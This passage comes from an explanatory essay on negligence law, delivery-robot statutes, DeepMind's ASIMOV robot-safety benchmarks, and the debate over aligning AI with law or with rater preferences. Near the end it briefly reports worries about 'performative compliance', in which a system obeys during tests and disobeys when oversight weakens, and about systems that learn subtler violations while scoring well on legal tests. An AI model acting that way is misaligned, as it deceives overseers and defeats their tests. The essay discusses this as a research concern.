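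A court must consider how the maker presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and how its ability to keep learning after sale affects it. Makers are also responsible for defects that later software updates under their control introduce. The weakness of this test is that "entitled to expect" sets no measurable level of safety. Judges will have to decide what the public may demand of a driverless car, and the first developers to go before them will have little guidance.

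Under the directive, if a defect and another person's carelessness together cause an injury, the maker owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover a share from the other person. In McGee's crash, Tesla would have owed the bystanders all of their compensation instead of the third it owed under Florida law, though European courts usually award much smaller sums, and the directive itself provides no punitive damages. A court must also presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

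A court must also presume a defect if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, a rule similar to negligence per se. Traffic rules usually apply to drivers rather than products, but Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to obey local traffic rules. If such a system speeds and hits someone, the violation could therefore count as evidence that the product is defective.

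Tesla's European system is driver assistance, and regulators allow it to exceed the speed limit by up to 10%. A pedestrian hit at 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone would have a harder case, because she would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect a car to keep to the limit even when a regulator has allowed it to go faster. The approval would be evidence for Tesla but probably not a complete defence, because the directive excuses defects that the law required, and no law requires a car to speed.

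## Delivery and household robots

The traffic code gives engineers, raters and courts a shared starting point, even when they disagree about whether to follow it. Many American states have only a short code for delivery robots, which carry food and groceries along pavements. Household robots have no such code, so what counts as safe in a home depends largely on who is judging.

### Pedestrians that must give way

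Most American laws on delivery robots treat them as a lower class of pedestrian. The Florida Senate's *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025) gives a robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk the rights and duties of a pedestrian, but it must yield to human pedestrians and must not "unreasonably interfere" with them or with traffic. West Virginia Legislature's *Rules for personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* and New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers* use nearly the same words. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces Missouri's and Utah's statutes, and Pittsburgh City Paper compares Pennsylvania's law with Washington's.

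| State | Some of the rules for delivery robots |
|---|---|
| Florida, West Virginia, New Hampshire | Yield to pedestrians; do not unreasonably interfere with them or with traffic |
| Utah | Yield to pedestrians; keep off roads with limits of 45 mph or more |
| Missouri | At most 10 mph on sidewalks; obey signals; do not block rights-of-way |
| Pennsylvania | At most 12 mph on sidewalks and 550 pounds; yield to pedestrians and cyclists |
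| Washington | At most 120 pounds |

Classifying a delivery robot as a pedestrian settles who has the right of way, but it is a poor guide to how fast the robot may reasonably pass a shop door. At Pennsylvania's weight and speed limits, a robot has about 50 times the kinetic energy of an 80-kilogram person walking at 3 mph. As with cars, keeping to the speed limit would not prove that the company had taken reasonable care.

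Operators tend to describe good conduct as good manners. On August 31, 2026, several Coco delivery robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk after setting off from their station and rerouting at the same time. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) quotes Coco's apology, which mentions being a good neighbour and the "safe and considerate operation" of its fleet. The runner who filmed the robots found them a nuisance, but they would have endangered a wheelchair user who had to go into the road to get past.

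### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026, a robot operated by Starship Technologies entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked hard, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. Up to nine passengers were injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

The operator, Starship, and the city's transport company disagree about what the robot did after the collision. Loštšin (2026), in *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*, reported that it left before the police arrived. The transport company said that leaving an accident without meeting one's legal obligations may be an offence. One official said, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," according to Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*. Starship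 replied that its data showed the robot staying at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* summarises both accounts. The police had yet to establish the facts.

Clearing the lane makes sense for a small robot that another vehicle could hit. But people would also expect a pedestrian who had caused such an accident to check on the passengers and leave a name. Starship could meet much the same duty by having a remote employee speak to the driver and keep the robot at the scene until the police arrived.

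Starship blamed the collision on the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. Its head of operations said "exceptional situations do occur". Collisions with buses do seem rare, since the only earlier one that Daily Baltic mentions in Tallinn was in 2020 and hurt nobody. But the conditions were not exceptional, because it is dark in Tallinn at 6 p.m. for months of the year and cities are full of lit advertisements. A pedestrian who can't tell which signal applies to her checks for the bus. Starship has rerouted its robots away from that junction, but this doesn't address similar lighting elsewhere.

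An American court may have to decide how much care a delivery robot must take around pedestrians. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) describes a suit over a robot that allegedly struck a woman repeatedly. Wilkins identifies the company as Starship and says the 73-year-old woman alleges that the robot kept ramming her as she tried to get up. If that is true, the first collision might be excusable, but the later ones are much harder to defend, because anyone who has just knocked a person down should stop.

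### Building tests from hospital reports

ASIMOV, a set of tests from Google DeepMind, is the most developed attempt to define safe conduct for indoor robots. The tests are for the AI models that increasingly plan robots' actions. They cover what Google DeepMind calls semantic safety, the common-sense precautions that nobody could list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, drew on short reports of 338,265 injury cases from American emergency departments in 2023, including one about a 19-year-old man who grabbed a hot flat iron. They used a language model to turn such reports into scenes and add actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scene, a school custodian has just mopped a hallway and can either put up "Wet Floor" signs or leave without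 them.

The image tests start with frames from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A model suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator edits the frame to show it. The model then writes instructions for the new picture, some desirable and some not. In one example, a recycling robot is told to ignore a watching child and keep crushing trash. The researchers also took some photographs and paired them with instructions that nobody can judge without seeing the photo, such as "Place finger under this".

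People labelled 1,140 of the 2,273 instructions in the evaluation set as desirable or undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues chose the word "desirable" because it includes preferences as well as injuries. A model's score, which they call its alignment rate, is the share of its answers that match the human labels.

Unlike Waymo's raters, ASIMOV's had no traffic law to apply, so "safe" mostly means what they judged to be safe. The hospital reports provide some factual basis because they show that certain accidents happen. But they don't record how often people do the same things without getting hurt, so nobody can use them to calculate the probability of injury for Hand's formula.

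### Writing rules for a robot

For each dangerous scene, the same process also has the model write a rule that would prevent the harm, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Software then checks each rule and adds it to the robot's constitution (the written instructions that the model reads before acting) only if the rule covers something new and doesn't conflict with the rest.

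In the next step, amendment, a language model invents a situation in which following the rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to allow for it, and repeats this until it finds no more exceptions or reaches a set number of rounds. Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm. In Rane's terms, amendment turns rules into standards, so the robot gets fewer absurd instructions but needs more judgement to follow them.

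Some of the generated rules are still absurd. In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because bananas are fragile. Another rule told robots not to touch door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution to suit the place where the robot will work.

They compared 339 constitutions, both with an ordinary model and with one that they had told to treat good as bad.

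| Constitution | Agreement with people, ordinary model | Agreement, model told to reverse good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| "Most Humans", two lines, amended once | 88.3% | 61.6% |
| "Good Person", two lines, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two results in the last row. With an ordinary model, those 128 rules, nearly 300,000 characters long, gain only about four points over no rules and do no better than two lines about a good person. Even that overstates the benefit, because the researchers picked the best of many constitutions and asked a vaguer question when the model had no constitution. Long constitutions are mainly useful as protection against a model that somebody has tampered with.

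"Good Person" and "Most Humans" scored almost the same. Negligence law depends on the difference between a careful person and a typical one, but these labels barely distinguish the two.

### The second version

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest object it can lift. For each written scenario, five raters said which injury was most likely, how severe it would be, and whether a proposed action would remove, reduce or increase the risk.

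These questions are closer to the legal test than "Is this desirable?". Severity corresponds to the loss L in Hand's formula, and an action's effect corresponds to a change in the probability P. None of the questions covers the burden of precaution B, so the answers can show that waiting is safer but not that a robot ought to wait.

In September 2025, three leading models identified the likely injury from text 92.3% of the time on average, but the best score for judging the effect of an action was 74%. Models did worse on video. When they had to point to objects that a robot could handle within its limits, they chose a forbidden one in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models probably do better. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on just 200 examples and cut its violation rate below that of every major model they tested, so this weakness at least looks fixable.

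The researchers discarded items on which raters disagreed too much. That is good practice for a test with one right answer per question, but it removes the close cases, which are the ones people argue about in court.

### The law that already applies indoors

Ordinary negligence law applies in a kitchen as it does on a road. The robot can't be sued, so a claim would be against the owner who used it carelessly or the company that designed it. Safety statutes usually won't cover how to carry a saucepan, so negligence per se will rarely help the victim. A jury would have to decide from the circumstances what reasonable care required.

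Product standards fill part of the gap. ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for service robots in homes and businesses. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a new edition will replace the 2014 one and base its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. The new edition, which was still a final draft in mid-2026, excludes industrial and medical robots. Compliance would be good evidence of careful design but, like custom, would not be conclusive. Limiting how hard a robot's arm may press against someone also does little to prevent burns when the arm is holding hot oil.

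In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. (Some older summaries give January 14, which the EU later corrected.) Murphy (2026) explains in *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* that the regulation replaces a 2006 directive and binds manufacturers directly, without national laws to put it into effect. Baker McKenzie (2025) lists autonomous mobile machinery and AI among the risks it addresses, and notes that machines sold before it applies must meet the old directive. EUROGIP gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety. Before selling a household robot, a manufacturer will therefore have to consider what happens if the robot fails to see a child. The EU's new liability directive covers compensation for any resulting harm.

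### A hot pan and a toddler

Suppose an owner tells a robot to carry a pan of hot oil from the stove to the dining table. A friend's two-year-old is sitting on the floor near the direct route. Nobody seems to have asked raters about this case, so the entries in their column of the table are guesses.

| What the robot does | The owner | Raters | Reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes within the child's reach | Gets dinner soonest | Nearly all object | Careless |
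| Passes two metres away | Hardly notices the detour | Disagree | Depends on its speed and what the child does |
| Waits until an adult is holding her | Finds it irritating every evening | Mostly accept it, though some call it fussy | Careful |

ASIMOV-2.0 would probably include the first case and drop the second, but the second is where a designer most needs an answer. Physics provides part of it. If the pan is 24 centimetres across and the oil is 2 centimetres below the rim, braking harder than about 1.6 metres per second squared spills the oil. Within that limit, a robot moving at 1 metre per second that takes half a second to respond needs 0.8 metres and 1.1 seconds to stop. A toddler coming towards it at the same speed covers 1.1 metres in that time, so the gap has to be at least 1.9 metres. If the robot moves at half that speed, it needs a gap of about 1.1 metres. Real oil sloshes,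 so both gaps would have to be larger. The toddler is still in danger after the robot stops, because she can walk up to it and pull the handle.

Waiting half a minute costs about 17 cents at $20 an hour. If a serious burn does $200,000 of harm, waiting is worthwhile whenever it lowers the chance of a burn by more than about 1 in 1.2 million. At a rate of one burn per 1.2 million dinners, a family that cooked every evening would expect to go more than 3,000 years without a burn, and its ratings would reflect dinners getting cold during the wait. A company with robots in 100,000 such homes would expect about 30 burns a year.

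Recording near misses could correct some of this. *From bits to atoms*, a 2026 survey of safety for robots and other embodied AI, describes a severity scale that puts an imminent risk requiring protective intervention in the same class as a minor injury. If the child grabs at the pan and the robot lifts it away just in time, the company should treat the episode as a failure, even though the owner may remember only that dinner arrived.

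The owner can accept a risk to himself, but not on behalf of a visiting child, who gave no instruction and doesn't understand the danger of hot oil. If he told a babysitter to carry the oil straight past the child, the babysitter should refuse or ask him to pick the child up first. One of DeepMind's generated constitutions rightly puts the safety of others above completing the robot's goals, but it leaves the robot to work out that two metres may be too close.

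## The general argument for aligning AI with law, and its critics

Asking what a babysitter should do with a pan of hot oil applies a standard of human conduct to a machine. Some legal scholars and computer scientists want developers to do this for AI systems of every kind, and call the approach legal alignment. "Alignment" usually means getting an AI system to do what people want in a way that respects their values. The field is young, and its main papers share several authors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars and does not try to state a consensus.

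### Law as a coach

Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, divides alignment into four problems:

- Control: the system has to pursue people's goals, with enough freedom to be useful.
- Orientation: developers have to decide whose goals those are.
- Divination: the system has to work out what people want from what they say and do.
- Ethics: it needs values that limit what it will do for them.

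The four overlap. Boeglin imagines a passenger who tells a Tesla to be "assertive", after which the car runs over a pedestrian. He thinks reasonable people could blame any of the four. The software may have served the passenger and ignored everyone else, or it may have misinterpreted "assertive".

Lawyers have long dealt with similar problems between people. An agent must stay within the authority a client gives him and put the client's interests before his own, but he also owes a duty of care to strangers. Courts interpret vague words by asking what a reasonable person would take them to mean. Rane describes a 1907 case in which an employee threatened to quit unless the company renewed his contract. The company's president told him, "go ahead, you're all right", and later said he had meant to return to the matter another time. The court held the company to a renewal, because a reasonable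 person would have taken the president's words as one. Similarly, "assertive" can mean brisk lane changes, but no reasonable person would take it as permission to endanger pedestrians.

Boeglin complains that developers use law to judge a system only after it has misbehaved. He wants them to use it as a source of worked examples from which the system can learn.

### Four arguments for law

Boeglin's first argument for aligning AI with law is that law is binding. Developers have to avoid liability anyway, so training a system on legal standards both aligns it and reduces their legal risk. A car trained on some other ethical theory might act defensibly and still get its maker sued. He also suspects that people accept a refusal more readily when the reason is legal, though the Tesla owners who object to driving at the speed limit are a counterexample.

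He also argues that law is workable because a court eventually has to decide who is liable, even in a dilemma that philosophers could debate indefinitely. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) add in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that law, after centuries of disputes, contains far more worked cases than the documents in which AI companies describe how their models should behave.

The third argument, that law is learnable, is weaker. Boeglin argues that statutes and reported cases supply many examples, and that lawyers agree about legality more than people agree about ethics. As evidence, he notes that American appeal courts affirm over 90% of the trial court decisions they review. But appeal judges defer to trial courts on many questions, so affirming a decision doesn't mean they would have made the same one. Lawyers also disagree about legality, as the Texas judges did over the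 lane rule. And reported cases seldom include the speeds, distances and sightlines that an engineer would need to turn a judgment into training data.

Of the four arguments, legitimacy is the most persuasive for driving. A cyclist has no say in how Tesla or Waymo chooses its raters, but she can vote for the legislators who write the traffic code. Companies' private choices can also cause resentment. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, recall the 2024 dispute over Google's Gemini image generator, which portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse. Critics accused the company of building its employees' politics into the product. Limits set by public law are easier to defend to people who disagree with the developer.

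O'Keefe and colleagues propose a narrower version of legal alignment, in which an AI agent serves its user loyally but refuses to break the law for them. They call an agent without that limit an "AI henchman". Loyalty alone is not enough, because the user may want something unlawful, as a driver who selects Tesla's Mad Max profile may. They worry most that government officials could use obedient machines to carry out illegal orders. They want rigorous compliance with core constitutional and criminal law in government, but accept that even law-following systems may occasionally break a law. Their proposal doesn't settle whether a car must stop at an empty junction.

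### Boeglin's replies to four objections

Critics can say that law is flawed and often protects the powerful. Boeglin replies that the remedy is to reform it for everyone, and that any rival set of rules would have worse problems. This reply is mostly convincing, but machines could make some of the law's flaws matter more. Kolt and colleagues observe that legislators write many laws expecting only partial enforcement. A self-driving car that obeyed every traffic law could disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers tacitly accept, such as speeding in a medical emergency.

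Law is also incomplete. Boeglin expects most AI systems to act on somebody's behalf, so they can often defer to that person when the law doesn't settle what to do. Deferring works well for choosing a route but badly when the lawful options affect other people, because the passenger has little reason to care whether a waiting robotaxi blocks the exit of a church garage.

One objection is that law is too burdensome, because nobody could check every statute before acting. Boeglin replies that a system can be "rule-guided" without being "rule-governed", a distinction he takes from the legal theorist Henry Prakken. It could concentrate on serious risks of breaking laws that carry meaningful penalties and that officials regularly enforce. This advice is sensible for an office assistant but awkward for a car. Police rarely ticket rolling stops, so a car that followed it literally might roll through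 the empty junction. It might also park in tow-away zones, where the expected fine can be about a dollar.

Boeglin also quotes a stricter procedure from O'Keefe, in which the system never does anything clearly illegal and weighs the expected legal consequences only when the law is unclear. A car following this procedure would stop at the sign. But legal consequences are a poor measure of danger even in unclear cases, because a car can follow others too closely for years before anyone sues. A traffic code is also short enough for a car to apply in full, so developers of self-driving cars have less need than most AI developers to let their systems weigh legal consequences.

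The last objection is that law is human-centred. Rules against conflicts of interest, for example, assume an agent who is tempted to put his own interests first, and a program may have no such temptation. Boeglin answers that the program's developer may be tempted, but concedes that some legal concepts will fit machines badly. Reasonable care fits automated driving fairly well, because a cyclist needs the same protection whether a person or a computer is steering.

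### The case for preferences

Raters can respond to something new much faster than a legislature or a court. If teenagers start standing in front of robotaxis as a prank, a developer can show raters a hundred such scenes within a week and learn what people think the car should do. A statute could take years, and a court couldn't rule until someone sued.

Raters can also judge conduct that no rule covers. No statute says how close to a puddle a car should stop, or whether it should wait while a passenger looks for her keys, but most people know good driving when they see it. Raters can also recognise exceptions that a rule's drafters forgot. An anxious passenger and a late one may prefer different lawful rides, and a system that learns from its users can give each the ride she wants. Advocates of law concede much of this. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a lower bound, necessary for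 safe and ethical AI but not sufficient.

Supporters of rater preferences can also reply to the charge that raters are selfish or careless by arguing for better-designed surveys. Developers can ask raters about safety and legality, as Waymo does in its scoring rubric, and train them to apply the standard.

### Preferences as evidence of a standard

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that this reply gives up on aligning a system with preferences. In their view, when raters judge whether an answer is harmless or a manoeuvre is safe, their judgments are data from which a machine can learn an approximation of a standard, rather than reports of what the raters want for themselves. The aim is to align the system with that standard. Tan and colleagues would choose standards that suit a system's social role, so an assistant should meet the standard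 of a good assistant, and self-driving cars should "follow the rules of the road".

They accept that learning a reward from people's choices is adequate for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another, as a shopper trades quality against cost. But a reward model puts everything on one scale, and people may be unwilling or unable to compare some values that way. Giving each trajectory a single number implies that some amount of smoothness makes up for some amount of danger, even if no rater believes it.

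People's choices are also weaker evidence of what they value than they seem. Tan and colleagues point out that people misjudge very high and very low probabilities, and that different combinations of goals and mistakes can explain the same behaviour. If a rater prefers the rolling stop, the fitted reward is the same whether she considered a one in sixty million chance of a serious collision and accepted it or never thought of the risk.

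Combining many raters' answers adds a further difficulty. Tan and colleagues cite a proof that the usual training method in effect combines them by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives options points for their place in each voter's ranking. For example, say 60 raters prefer a roll to a full stop, and a full stop to a long wait at the line. Another 40 prefer the full stop, then the long wait, then the roll. With two points for first place and one for second, the totals are:

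| Option | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Full stop | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Long wait | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The full stop wins, although most raters prefer the roll to it. If the developer had left out the long wait, the roll would have won by 60 to 40. So whether the roll or the stop wins can depend on which other options the developer happened to show.

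Equal votes may also be unfair to people who bear the harm. Tan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes out copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but the copyright holders may deserve a veto. In other cases, developers could recruit raters from the group most at risk, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. On roads, this would give cyclists and pedestrians much more influence than passengers. Someone would object to cars moving at all, so a veto would have to be limited to reasonable objections.

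Tan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, but they don't set out a finished procedure. This is a serious gap for new kinds of AI system. Drivers, however, already have a standard that legislators and courts have argued over for a century, so the critique of preferences is easier to apply to cars than to chatbots.

### Is a jury just another panel of raters?

The hardest objection to the legal standard is that "reasonable" may mean only what jurors say it means, in which case a developer might as well ask a much larger group of raters. Where no statute settles the matter, a jury of ordinary people decides whether a driver took reasonable care, and judges seldom give jurors Hand's formula to apply. Rane, who favours the reasonable person as a target for AI, compares jurors' past experience to training data.

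| | Jury in a negligence trial | A developer's raters |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Local residents called at random, after both sides have had a chance to object | People whom the developer recruits |
| Whether the injured are heard | Yes, they usually bring the case | Rarely |
| What they know about the outcome | Somebody was hurt | Usually, nobody was |
| Who instructs them | A judge, in public | The developer |
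| Reasons they give | Usually only answers on a verdict form | Sometimes an itemised list of faults |
| Who can overturn the result | The trial judge or a higher court | The developer |

A jury can be more representative than a panel of raters. Motional recruited only experienced drivers as raters, which makes sense for judging driving but leaves out people who only walk or cycle, who can serve on a jury. But a jury is very small, and twelve different people might decide the same case differently.

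Hindsight can bias both jurors and raters. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those who judged the question in advance, 24% thought the city should take the precaution, while 57% of those who learned that a flood had happened thought the city was negligent for not taking it. Jurors may demand too much care because they see the cases that ended in injury, while raters may demand too little because they mostly see clips that ended well.

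Raters can explain their judgments better than jurors. Kolt and colleagues praise legal institutions for requiring decision-makers to justify themselves, but that requirement applies much more to judges and agencies than to juries. For example, a Waymo rater who deducts points for a late reaction has explained more than a jury that ticks "yes" beside "negligent".

The main difference is that an appeal court can correct a jury's mistake, as one did in *Drury v. Ryan*. A jury's verdict also binds only the parties, whereas a reward model's errors affect every car that a developer trains with it. A developer could adopt some of the safeguards of a jury trial by recruiting pedestrians as raters, stopping each clip at the moment of decision, reading raters the standard jury instruction and letting an outsider review the results. The scores would then be better evidence of reasonable care, though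 a court could still disagree with them.

### What people mean by "reasonable"

In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), the law professor Kevin Tobia tested how lay people understand the word "reasonable". He asked different groups of participants for the average, ideal or reasonable amount of something. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the reasonable. Across several legal subjects, including loan interest and lawyers' fees, the reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal.

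This supports Rane's claim that the reasonable person differs from the average one, but it also shows that people's idea of "reasonable" depends partly on what they think is normal. If raters believe that most drivers roll through stop signs at 8 mph, they may well call 3 mph reasonable, even though the traffic code requires a full stop. Tobia's questions weren't about driving, so the size of any such effect on judgments about driving is unknown.

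Language models can reproduce some of these judgments. In *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), the law professor Yonathan Arbel compared people with models in randomised experiments, using more than 10,000 simulated judgments. Some models followed the human patterns closely. In negligence cases, they gave more weight to social cues than to the economic efficiency of a precaution, as people did. An engineer could therefore use a model as a cheap first guess at how jurors might react. Such predictions are useful before a trial but less useful for deciding how much risk a fleet should take, because a model that copies people's deference to custom might also have excused the tugs without radios in *The T.J. Hooper*.

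### Place, injustice and motive

Law varies from place to place, and Kolt and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the law where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer is based or where its actions have effects. The question is difficult for a chatbot with users in a hundred countries but usually easy for a car, which is subject to the traffic code of the place where it is driving. The developer still has to keep the car's rules up to date for every state it enters.

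Local law can also be unjust. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system must refuse to carry out laws that support genocide or slavery, but they find less extreme cases difficult. An example is a tax law that falls mainly on a minority without the votes to change it. Letting a system choose which laws to obey would give its developer a great deal of power, and one suggested safeguard is to fall back on international human rights law. Traffic rules seldom raise this problem. A developer can't justify a rolling stop by calling a stop sign unjust when it is only inconvenient.

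A more practical worry is that a system may know the law and break it anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that no current training method guarantees obedience to any set of instructions, including legal ones. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of their proposal, warns of "performative compliance", in which a system obeys during tests and disobeys when oversight weakens. Kolt and colleagues also worry that developers will train systems to score well on legal tests while the systems learn subtler violations.

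One remedy they discuss is for a system to treat law as a standard for its own conduct, instead of merely avoiding punishment. It is unclear how anyone would verify that. Courts can mostly decide cases without knowing a person's motives, and Rane notes that contract law relies on outward words and acts. The same approach suits driving, because a pedestrian is equally safe whether the car yields out of respect for the law or because training made yielding likely. But the car's behaviour has to be tested in many situations, since a simple stop-sign test would not show whether the car then accelerates past a hedge that blocks its view.

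### Combining law and preferences

Most people in this debate would use both law and preferences. In O'Keefe and colleagues' design, law limits the options and preferences determine the choice among those that remain, much as HAVA's written rules limit what its learned norms can permit. A car's planner would discard unlawful trajectories and then pick the remaining one with the highest reward.

The alternative is to make law one weighted term. The planner subtracts a penalty from the reward of any trajectory that breaks a rule, then picks the one with the highest total. This is easier to train, and the car always has a trajectory to follow. But the car will break the rule whenever raters prefer the unlawful option strongly enough to outweigh the penalty. In the standard reward model, if a share p of raters prefers one option to another, the first option's reward is higher by ln(p/(1 − p)).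 The gap is 1.1 if three in four prefer a rolling stop to a full one, 2.9 if 19 in 20 do, and 4.6 if 99 in 100 would rather the car crossed a line than hit a fallen cyclist.

| Design | Junction where 3 in 4 prefer the roll | Junction where 19 in 20 prefer it | Cyclist falls, oncoming lane clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' reward alone | Rolls | Rolls | Swerves |
| Literal traffic code as a limit | Stops | Stops | Brakes in its lane and hits him |
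| Code as a limit, with legal excuses included | Stops | Stops | Swerves |
| Penalty of 2 for any breach | Stops | Rolls | Swerves |

A penalty between 2.9 and 4.6 would give the lawful result in all three scenes, but not at a junction where raters were even more impatient. The developer could raise the penalty until the car broke a rule at no more than, say, one junction in a thousand. That resembles the "acceptably low risk" of an infraction in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. However, the remaining breaches would tend to occur where raters most wanted them, so they would look more like a policy than occasional mistakes.

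A limit with excuses handles these scenes best, but someone has to write the excuses. The Ford and Stanford principles, for example, include them for emergencies. If every available trajectory breaks some rule, the developer also needs an order of priority among the rules or a safe fallback, such as the German requirement to stop and ask a supervisor.

Reasonable care is harder to use as a limit than a stop sign is, because someone has to express it as a number. At the junction with the hedge, that number is the largest acceptable chance of hitting an unseen cyclist. Raters can help show which speeds people find alarming, and crash data can help estimate the risk, but neither determines how much risk the car may impose on the cyclist.
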